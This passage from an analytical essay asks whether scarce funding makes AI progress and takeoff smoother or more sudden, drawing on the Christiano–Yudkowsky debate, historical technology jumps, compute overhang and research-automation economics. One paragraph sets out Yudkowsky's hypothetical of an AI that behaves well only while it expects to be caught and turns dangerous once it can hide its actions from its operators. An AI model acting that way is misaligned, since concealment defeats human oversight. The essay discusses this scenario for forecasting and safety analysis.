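But the boom has also made many researchers rich enough to need no investors. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million in equity after the listing. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* notes that Reuters could not verify the estimate, and the employees can sell their shares only in stages. A researcher with $100 million could pay a small team for years and test many new methods, but could not pay for even one frontier training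 run, which costs about $500 million. A funding squeeze could therefore leave fewer developers at the frontier and more small groups looking for cheaper ways to reach it.

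## Are sudden jumps more likely in poorly funded fields?

A shortage of money might make sudden jumps more likely if it pushed AI research towards small groups. Christiano thinks that progress is smooth where many well-funded groups compete, and that jumps come mostly where few people have tried. If he is right, the third premise of the scarcity argument has the effect of money backwards.

### Why competition should smooth progress

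Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very valuable. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world. So investors should fund the weaker systems first, and those systems should appear first.

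Christiano discussed funding further in September 2021, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI. He expects people to improve a technology more easily when they have spent little on it. A lagging project can leap forward by adopting a trick it lacked, but the leading project in a well-funded field already uses the tricks that are easy to find, so its next improvement is usually small.

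Suppose a technology has ten undiscovered improvements, each of which doubles its performance. If competing teams find one a year, performance doubles every year and is 1,024 times higher after ten years. If nobody looks for nine years and a capable team then finds all ten improvements in the tenth year, the same 1,024-fold gain happens in a single year.

The jump in this example requires years of neglect followed by a serious effort, not just a small budget. A field that remains poorly funded may continue to progress slowly. Christiano accepted something similar in the debate when he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

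The two men disagreed about the game of Go. According to *The Problem*, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Christiano attributed this to lone programmers having set the standard until DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the game. He thought the jump was equal to only a few years of earlier progress, and that playing strength would look much less surprising plotted against research spending than against time. He admitted he didn't know the history in much detail, so his account of Go is closer to a prediction than to evidence.

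He was also less certain than his argument may suggest. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his own definition, and a 10% to 20% chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

### Smooth inputs and uneven abilities

Yudkowsky had wanted a more exact version of this dispute for years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in improving an intelligence, and state which historical observations would rule that curve out. MIRI (2013), the research institute where he worked, presented the 93-page report as describing an open problem in its research.

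Yudkowsky relies most on the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at things like making stone tools and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that a small addition to a mind can produce a very large gain in general ability.

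Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Qualities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, but AI developers want usefulness and will add whatever produces it as early as they can. Yudkowsky grants that evolution differs from engineering, but thinks the example still shows that such a step is possible. That seems correct, though the example doesn't show how likely developers are to take the whole step at once. Customers will pay for partial improvements, which gives developers a reason to take smaller steps.

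If a single improvement is worth a factor of 1,024, no amount of competition can divide it into ten doublings. More money would only help someone find it sooner. The disagreement is therefore about whether most undiscovered improvements are small, as Christiano's argument requires.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a rich field funds every promising idea. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, its first champion Go program, other companies were investing billions in better software, but he knew of no other team of about 15 people using a large company's chips to attempt the same thing. He thinks important advances often come from areas with too little investment for anyone to duplicate the work. A decisive AI method could begin in such an area while other developers spend a trillion dollars on something else.

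Small gains in ability can also cause abrupt changes in behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from the people who run it. It has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. If it improves by a few percentage points and becomes confident of hiding everything, it loses that reason, and anyone watching would see a harmless system turn dangerous.

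Christiano complained that this view makes few predictions that anyone could check before it is too late. He and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and mostly failed, but they did disagree about how much money would go into AI. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions before AI took over most research. Yudkowsky said that a boom on that scale sounded nearly impossible on his model. Yearly capital expenditure on AI has since come close to $1 trillion. Most of that pays for data centres and chips, so the comparison is loose, but Christiano clearly had the more accurate view of the years before takeoff. This is weaker evidence about takeoff itself, where their disagreement matters most.

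### Where does a field end?

Whether a field is crowded depends on where you draw its boundary. In 1903 few people were seriously trying to build a powered aeroplane. More were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships, and a huge number were working on ways to travel. Yudkowsky uses the Wright brothers as an example of a small team making a breakthrough in one part of a big field. Christiano can answer that powered flight was a field of its own, with few people working in it.

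A table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* lists the Wright brothers as a big plausible discontinuity in aviation. Their effect on travel was much less sudden. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives their aeroplane a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, and this comparison favours the aeroplane because it uses its top speed but a ship's average.

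Early aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic, which required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time they had that range, they had also become far faster. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in about 16 hours, at around four times the record speed of a liner. Sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes therefore showed up as a single large jump in the transatlantic speed record.

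So a field's boundary has to follow from the measure people care about, and a forecaster has to choose that boundary before knowing who will win. Otherwise anyone can explain a jump afterwards by saying that the winner's method was an uncrowded field of its own. For someone worried about losing control of AI, that measure is probably something like the ability to do research, persuade people or break into computers. Thousands of well-funded people now work on AI that does those things, which favours Christiano's view, but a new method could still start in work that their budgets don't cover.

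Christiano expects such methods to come with some warning. A new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, and in a big field people invest heavily in it before it pulls ahead. AlexNet doesn't fit that pattern well, because people rushed to invest only after it won. But image recognition was a small field in 2012, and he thinks such surprises shrink relative to a field as it grows.

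### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts spent several years looking for jumps in the history of technology, but it didn't have a random sample of technologies to work from. According to Discover Magazine, the group offered to pay for examples, which anyone could submit, ideally with measurements over time. People tend to submit technologies they have heard made a leap, so the collection is useful for studying what jumps look like but not for estimating how common they are.

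Researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, extending that trend either as a straight line or as exponential growth. They also judged whether the earlier record was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful. Across 37 trends, Grace reports ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once and five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too short, sparse or erratic for the departure to be remarkable.

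The ten largest were:

| Event | Year | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by human means |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and military loads across the Atlantic |
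| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Effectiveness of explosives |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1958 | Speed of military loads across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Not all sudden jumps mattered. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Some important inventions also caused no jump on the obvious measure. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend.

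The size of a jump can also depend on the curve used to project past growth. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time when measured against a straight line or steady exponential growth. But the warships used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration is projected forward, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic, where a technology is no use until it can make the whole crossing, so steady progress on range or reliability can produce a jump whatever the budget. The George Washington Bridge is closer to an example of Yudkowsky's decisive idea, because a new theory let engineers build a much thinner deck for its length.

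The list only partly fits Christiano's argument. Few of these records were set where many people were competing on the measure that jumped, and Grace suggests that Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay the Atlantic cable, may have brought it forward by years. But hardly any of the projects were poorly funded, and most were single, very expensive undertakings on a scale that few others had attempted. The small number of people trying seems to have mattered more in these cases than a shortage of money, and a rich sponsor could cause the jump by deciding to fund an attempt.

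### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the most difficult case for the view that generous funding makes progress smooth. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

On those rounded figures, effectiveness had doubled twice in a thousand years, or once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, so the bomb arrived more than 5,000 years ahead of that trend. On a straight line, which adds only 0.0015 a year, it arrived about three million years early. The two estimates are very different, but they support the same conclusion.

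The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. This fits one part of Christiano's view, because physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years earlier and few people had worked on a weapon before one government made an enormous effort.

But a richer explosives industry in the 1930s probably would not have made the change gradual, because physics largely determined the size of the jump. An atomic nucleus stores vastly more energy for its weight than ordinary explosives, which release chemical energy, and small improvements to TNT would not have closed that gap. The sponsor's money did affect when the jump came.

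Fission also has a threshold. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows only if each split causes more than one further split on average. Starting from a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 successors per neutron leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22 billion. Yudkowsky uses these two values to show how changing a design by a fifth of a percent can completely alter its behaviour. Weaker piles of uranium existed before the first one that could sustain a reaction, but they gave almost no useful power.

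Christiano doesn't deny any of this. He says that in the nuclear case people could give excellent reasons in advance to expect a break with the past, and that he has seen no comparable reason for AI. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI is such a reason, and its effect depends on research no longer needing people. Without such a mechanism, one example from physics is weak evidence about software, but it does refute the general claim that a big budget prevents jumps.

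### AI in its best-funded years

AI should offer a better test, because developers have spent very large sums on it since 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as Ho and colleagues did, shows the same acceleration in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score then rose by about 15 points a year. A later update, with data to September 2026, found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the trend became steeper once and then stayed fairly straight.

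Results on one new test, ARC-AGI-3, look very different. It puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. That score comes from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison.

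Both records can be accurate because a percentage score exaggerates change in the middle of its range. A system that solves almost no puzzles can improve a great deal before its score moves much, and then the same rate of improvement soon lets it solve most of them. A score of 0.5%, for example, means odds of about 1 to 199. If the odds triple every month, the score goes to 1.5% after one month, 4% after two, 12% after three, 29% after four and 55% after five. The real scores followed almost exactly that path. The match may be partly luck, since there are only three scores and the first is so close to zero. But steady improvement could produce these scores without a sudden leap in underlying ability.

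Averaging also hides such changes. If one test out of forty gains 60 percentage points and the rest don't change, a plain average rises by only 1.5 points. Epoch AI's index is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also measures broad ability, so it can rise steadily even if particular skills improve sharply, as long as those improvements happen at different times.

The index contains nothing close to a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which requires at least ten years of progress at once. At 14 points a year, that would be 140 points, but the index rose only about 41 points in total from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. However, this standard can miss large advances in a fast-moving field. A single new model that delivered two years of progress would not count as even a moderate jump, yet it could make every safety test from the year before obsolete. Progress on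 ARC-AGI-3 can't be measured in years because nobody had a trend for it before March.

The index of broad ability rose steadily while rich developers competed hard, which is moderate evidence for Christiano's view. The evidence would be stronger if we could compare the field with a poorly funded version of itself. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 also fit his view if developers had paid little attention to such puzzles before the test appeared, but outsiders can't see how much effort they made.

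One result from the same day supports Yudkowsky more. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context. Different software around the same model closed nearly all of the remaining gap, even though AI is the best-funded field of technology. That software may suit these puzzles unusually well, and the gain may not carry over to other work. But someone testing AI for a dangerous skill could likewise see a score rise from near zero in spring to high by autumn while an overall index of AI capability stayed on trend.

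## Can a funding squeeze store up a later jump?

A funding squeeze could make AI progress steeper later, because once funding returns, developers can make up several years of postponed growth in a short time. Progress would probably be faster for a few years, but well short of the jumps that AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. The steepness depends mostly on how fast spending can recover.

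### How an overhang builds up

In the first section's example, spending grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose investors instead hold it flat for five years. Chips and methods keep improving, so effective compute still grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year, but developers can't afford the larger systems they would otherwise have built, which leaves unused room to grow, called the overhang.

In the sixth year the money comes back, and spending rises at once to the level it would have reached after five years of normal growth. That is an increase of 2.5⁵, or about 98-fold. Chips and methods improve as usual that year, so effective compute grows

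98 × 1.4 × 3 ≈ 410-fold.

| Effective compute (start = 1) | No freeze | Five-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| After five years | 128,000 | 1,300 |
| After six years | 1,340,000 | 536,000 |
| Growth in the sixth year | 10.5-fold | 410-fold |

The rise is much steeper, but effective compute never gets ahead of where it would have been without the freeze, and even after the release it is still behind by a factor of 2.5. By AI Impacts' measure, this isn't much of a jump either. Without a freeze, 410-fold growth takes about 2.6 years, so the release year contains only about 1.6 years of extra progress.

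The freeze gives people two more years to study the weaker systems but over a year less to study the stronger ones. Without it, effective compute takes about three years to grow 1,300-fold and another two years to grow a further 98-fold. With it, the first increase takes five years and the second about nine months.

An overhang builds up only if some inputs stop while others continue. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, includes a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then carries on. Takeoff comes twenty years later but is exactly as fast. Similarly, a squeeze that stopped chip design and AI research along with spending would build up very little overhang.

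### Altman's case for going early

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the idea of overhang to argue for building AGI soon. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt and put regulation in place. Altman added, in a passage that *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes, that shorter timelines are more likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

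He didn't spell out his reasoning, but one participant in the discussion offered a plausible version. If developers build AGI as soon as they can, it will need an enormous amount of compute, and they will have to wait for more chips before they can go much further. If they delay work on it for ten years, chips will have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and whoever built it could then expand it very quickly.

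Another participant objected that there was still plenty of room to increase compute. If AGI had arrived very soon, developers would still have been far below the limit of what they could buy, which is when the overhang is largest. Later spending supports this objection. GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million, and leading runs now cost about $500 million. If GPT-4 had been AGI in 2023, OpenAI and its rivals could have increased spending on a single run more than tenfold, with money that investors did provide within a few years.

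According to the same discussion, AGI could take ten years in two ways. Developers could work on it continuously, using better chips as they come out, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Only the pause would leave a large stock of unused computing power, so Altman's argument works better against a long pause than against slow, steady progress.

Altman also tried to raise a huge sum to make more AI chips, which critics thought contradicted his argument. In the chip discussion, a participant who works on AI hardware defended him by imagining a world that ignores AI for another twenty years while compute gets 256 times cheaper. Hardware worth $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly train an extremely capable system on it. New AI chips, by contrast, are used immediately, so developers see what each increase in compute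 does before they add the next. An opponent replied that building more chips is an odd way to avoid having too many. Both points seem right. Using chips promptly prevents a hidden stockpile, but a much more efficient AI could later run on those same chips.

### Does early research help more than early spending?

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out a better argument for moving early, though he doesn't accept it. If researchers find most of the easy improvements in methods now, further progress will depend on compute, which grows slowly, and people notice when somebody orders a billion dollars' worth of it. If they don't, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find those improvements and become far more capable on the hardware it already has.

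Alexander doubts that losing time now would reliably gain time later, or that the later time would be worth so much more. The plan also needs companies and governments to behave well at the crucial moment. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues more firmly that anyone who wants to speed up AI for safety's sake should have to meet a much higher standard of evidence.

If the argument is right, it favours early research on methods much more than early spending on chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the difference explicit. In this model,

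capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency).

Spending, hardware efficiency (price-performance) and software efficiency (algorithmic efficiency) each start with a fixed amount of unused potential. Before takeoff, developers use up a constant share of what remains each year. Takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, so if high spending has supplied more of that capability, hardware and software efficiency have supplied less, and more of their potential is left for takeoff. Developers can then use up the software potential fastest, because they don't have to wait for new factories.

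In the model, a company that has just trained an AI can also use the same computer to run many copies of it as researchers. With 100 times the investment, it can run about ten times as many copies, and the model assumes that these produce a little over three times as much research.

The author then assumed that developers use up the potential in investment three times as fast before takeoff. Takeoff's peak speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year without the second effect, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author chose several settings arbitrarily, including one that makes progress about 100 times faster once takeoff begins, and calls the results far more illustrative than predictive. Raising investment early makes takeoff faster if AGI comes soon. If AGI is so far off that spending will reach its maximum first anyway, early investment doesn't change the speed of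 takeoff, and it gives people longer to study capable systems.

Pausing research on methods has much the same effect as raising investment, because it also leaves more improvements undiscovered when takeoff begins. By the same logic, a funding squeeze would make takeoff slower if it cut spending on chips but let research on methods continue, and faster if it mainly stopped research. A real squeeze would probably reduce both, since researchers need chips for their experiments, so the model can't be used to tell whether scarce money makes takeoff faster.

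One reply to the model is that it underestimates the benefit of spending early. The model treats the room to increase spending as fixed, but that room doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. On this view, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run is what matters. If developers use only a small share while the stock keeps growing, they can later use a much larger share all at once.

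### Less room to grow

Heavy spending now also makes it harder to increase spending quickly later. A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* notes that rapidly rising investment drives part of today's progress. Investment growth may well slow before AI transforms the economy, because companies already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars can't easily keep multiplying their spending.

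Companies have since gone well past that. From a base of about $1 trillion a year, a 98-fold increase in capital expenditure would come to $98 trillion, close to everything the world produces in a year, so total spending on AI can't repeat the release in the example. Spending on a single training run still could, because a 98-fold increase on $500 million is $49 billion, which several companies could pay if they could get the chips. Most of the remaining overhang is the possibility of using far more of the existing chips for one run.

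Grace describes a simple case in which pushing ahead doesn't bring powerful AI sooner. If the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year, spending more of it now only means slower growth later, and the world spends longer with AI that is informative but not yet catastrophic. She finds this plausible but knows of no decisive analysis, and thinks the argument could go either way. In her simple case, a funding squeeze would shorten the warning period without changing when powerful AI arrives.

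### Why lost growth seldom comes back at once

The one-year release in the example is unrealistic because investors can move money much faster than anyone can build what it pays for. If developers spent 98 times as much on chips that gave 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, they would need about 137 times as much new computing power as the year before, but the computing power of AI chips sold has lately grown about 2.5-fold a year. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and a company that stopped hiring for five years can't hire people with five years' experience of large training runs.

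If spending took five years to return to its old path, it would grow 6.25-fold a year and effective compute would grow about 26-fold a year. That is about 40% more doublings a year than with 10.5-fold growth. Keeping up with this growth would be uncomfortable, but it is far slower than 410-fold growth.

Other technologies provide little support for the idea that progress jumps after being held back. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something outside a technology interrupted its progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. He found no good example.

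Land speed records came closest to this pattern. They stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and made no significant progress until 1963. In the meantime engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. That year a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again before quite returning to the old trend. Few people were trying to break the record and their budgets were small, so someone might have used a jet engine earlier if more had depended on the record.

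The capacity of optical cables fits the expected shape better, with a pause and then a rapid return to trend. But the pause was technical, because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work together, so it is weak evidence about a shortage of money. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong discussion of the post, adds the US navy between the world wars as a somewhat similar case, but the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics, and no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

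Heninger was mainly interested in legal bans, and one of his explanations is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. That doesn't apply to a funding squeeze, since investors can change their minds in a month. His other explanations do apply. Investment in a new technology depends on excitement that may not fully return. Skilled people who leave return more slowly than money does, and students choose other careers. AI companies also buy a large share of the chips they depend on, so a fall in AI spending would slow improvements in those chips.

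A reader's comment on the post objects that AI may be different because compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses work on the most advanced systems. This objection was more convincing when AI accounted for little of chipmakers' revenue. They now earn so much from AI that a long funding squeeze would probably reduce their research budgets too.

Suppose that during the five-year freeze, the amount of calculation a dollar buys grows only 1.2-fold a year, and better methods raise effective compute only 1.8-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 47-fold during the freeze, compared with 1,300-fold in the original example. If money returns in the sixth year and everything else goes back to normal, effective compute still grows 410-fold that year, but it ends up at about 1/70 of what it would have been without a freeze. It is then nearly two years behind, and more money can't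 immediately remove that delay.

Researchers might recover some of that lost progress quickly. Some ideas, like the transformer, are cheap to discover but expensive to exploit. These could pile up during a funding squeeze, and developers would adopt several at once when money returned.

### Moravec's plateau

AI may already have been through one long overhang. In 1998, Moravec claimed that the computing power available to AI laboratories had stayed flat from about 1960 to 1990. If the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every two years, it grew about 33,000-fold over that period, and AI researchers used almost none of the gain.

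OpenAI's history of training compute doesn't fit Moravec's account well, since it shows the compute used to train well-known learning systems doubling about every two years from 1959. Both could be right if Moravec was describing a typical laboratory and OpenAI counted the most ambitious projects.

Even if Moravec was right, no sudden jump in capability followed. Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, and the extra computing power was of limited use without large training datasets.

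AlexNet is a better example of a release, and the rapid growth in training compute began with it. It ran on graphics processors that chipmakers had spent years improving for video games, much as engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. The overhang came from hardware that another industry had paid for. That seems less likely to happen again now that the AI industry pays for so much of its own hardware.

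### DeepSeek and forced economy

Scarcity can also push developers to find better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for models that came close to the best American ones, although the United States restricted the chips it could buy. Its engineers designed networks that use only a small part of the model for each word, and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster. These methods did save money, but the low cost that made headlines covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, so it understated what it would have cost anyone else to do the same.

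Suppose a developer doubles its efficiency because it is short of chips, and later gets ten times as many. Its effective compute rises 20-fold in total, including a tenfold increase when the chips arrive. Without the shortage, it might have received the chips gradually and put less effort into using them efficiently. In that case, the shortage made its early progress smaller and its later progress larger.

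DeepSeek published its methods, however, so richer companies could immediately apply its efficiency gains on far more chips. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no visible jump after DeepSeek's models appeared. But in a worldwide squeeze, there might be no company rich enough to make full use of such gains until funding returned.

Chinese developers still needed chips despite their thrift, as the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot AI in late 2026 showed. Better methods seem to have made up for part of the shortage, so a funding squeeze would cause less delay than a simple calculation would give, and developers would have somewhat better methods when funding recovered.

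### Cheap compute after a bust

A funding collapse could leave behind data centres that are already paid for. The unsold servers and falling rental rates of late 2026 may be an early sign of this, though CoreWeave's rising prices are evidence against it. If some builders went bankrupt, their creditors would sell the data centres for much less than they had cost, and the new owners could charge lower rents.

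Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and then fails, and a buyer pays $3 billion for it. Of the rent the company charged developers, 70% covered construction and 30% covered electricity and other running costs. The new owner needs 21% of the old rent to cover its purchase price (30% of the 70%), plus the same 30% for running costs, so it can cut the rent by about half. Developers with unchanged budgets can then rent about twice as much compute. That doubling equals about two years of ordinary improvement in price-performance, but only three and a half months of growth in effective compute at the rate in the first section's example.

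Similarly, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than their customers needed, and many went bankrupt soon after 2000. The cable stayed in the ground, and new owners could sell its capacity cheaply to the internet companies that grew up over the following decade.

Fibre keeps its value much longer than chips do. It can last for decades, and better equipment at each end lets the same cable carry more data. After a chip has sat idle for five years, new chips offer more than five times as much calculation for the price, and the old chip still uses as much electricity as before. The buildings and grid connections would keep more of their value. Since a new connection can take years, a developer that bought them after a bust could install new chips much sooner than one that had to build a new site.

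Most developers would be short of money just when compute was cheap. One with large reserves, as Anthropic had after its listing, could buy or rent the data centres of several failed rivals and use them together. Its computing power might then rise suddenly, even though the world had gained no new chips.

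## Would limits on money still hold once AI does AI research?

If AI systems could do AI research as well as people, a developer could run thousands of copies of a good researcher on its own chips. Skilled labour would no longer be scarce, and money would limit only compute. Progress might then accelerate on hardware that developers already own, as AI improved its own software and the better software did more research. This possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, is the hardest objection to the scarcity argument.

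Once AI does AI research, limited funding could prevent a sudden jump in capability only if a shortage of compute would hold research back no matter how many AI researchers a developer could run. Nobody knows whether it would, and the best attempt to find out produced two opposite answers.

### Plentiful labour on a fixed stock of chips

AI research takes both thinking and experiments. Economists often describe the combination of two such inputs with this function:

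Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. *α* is the weight given to compute, and *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output however much of the other is added.

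Suppose *α* is 0.5 and compute, labour and output all start at 1. A developer then gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and output is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^−1)^−1 ≈ 2.

If σ is 2, *ρ* is 0.5 and output is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^0.5)^2 ≈ 266.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output if compute also doubles | Ceiling without more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
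| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 26 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 45 | None |
| 2 | 266 | 273 | None |

With σ at 0.5, money matters as much as ever. The first tenfold increase in labour raises output to 1.8 times its starting level, and the next hundredfold increase adds only another 10%. After that, output grows only as fast as the developer can buy chips. With σ at 2, doubling the compute adds less than 3%, so a funding squeeze would hardly slow research.

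In the row for an elasticity of 0.9, compute does set a ceiling, but research can speed up 512-fold before reaching it. So the elasticity has to be well below 1 for the rise to be gradual.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, cover headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

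Their method assumes that companies try to do research as cheaply as possible. Compute became much cheaper over the decade compared with researchers' pay, so companies had a reason to use more of it per employee. How far they went reveals σ:

compute per employee ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means that a company whose wages double relative to the price of compute uses about six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

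Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, in which case progress depends on how many of these experiments a company can run. Leading models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as if they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

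The two versions differ on whether people can learn how a large model will behave by testing small ones. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, described earlier, give some support to both. Some improvements are worth much more at large scale, which is a reason to test at large scale. But the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in networks with at most 29 million weights, so a careful researcher could have seen the trend with little compute.

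The data can't settle the matter either. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but one that grew or shrank over the years would.

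The higher estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but their own theory treats 1 as the decisive threshold, and 0.89 is below it. Below 1, their model allows an explosion only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier to find that human researchers could have started one without AI, a condition they find fairly implausible.

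### AI researchers need chips too

The example above treated the extra labour as free. In practice, the number of automated researchers depends on how many chips run them and how efficient the software is, and a chip running a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. A shortage of money therefore also limits how much AI labour a developer has.

AI labour is cheap at present. Willison (2026) describes a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs by themselves) rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, 250 working days cost $150,000, which is small compared with a leading researcher's pay. But 1,000 times as much help at the same price would cost $150 million a year per researcher, so on a fixed budget an increase that large has to come from more efficient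 AI.

More copies of the same AI may also add little. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, The Decoder reports, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then let six AI models each spend up to $10,000 improving an already fast version. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the models found some improvements cheaply, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

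Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Once it has cleared the branches it can reach, a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick. If this is right, a developer with plenty of AI labour still has to wait for a more capable agent, which may require a bigger, more expensive training run. The contest may exaggerate the problem, though, because people had already found most of the easy improvements before the agents began.

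### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Even if AI does all the research and a shortage of experiments never holds it back, an explosion isn't certain. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but those researchers face harder problems because the easy ideas have already been found.

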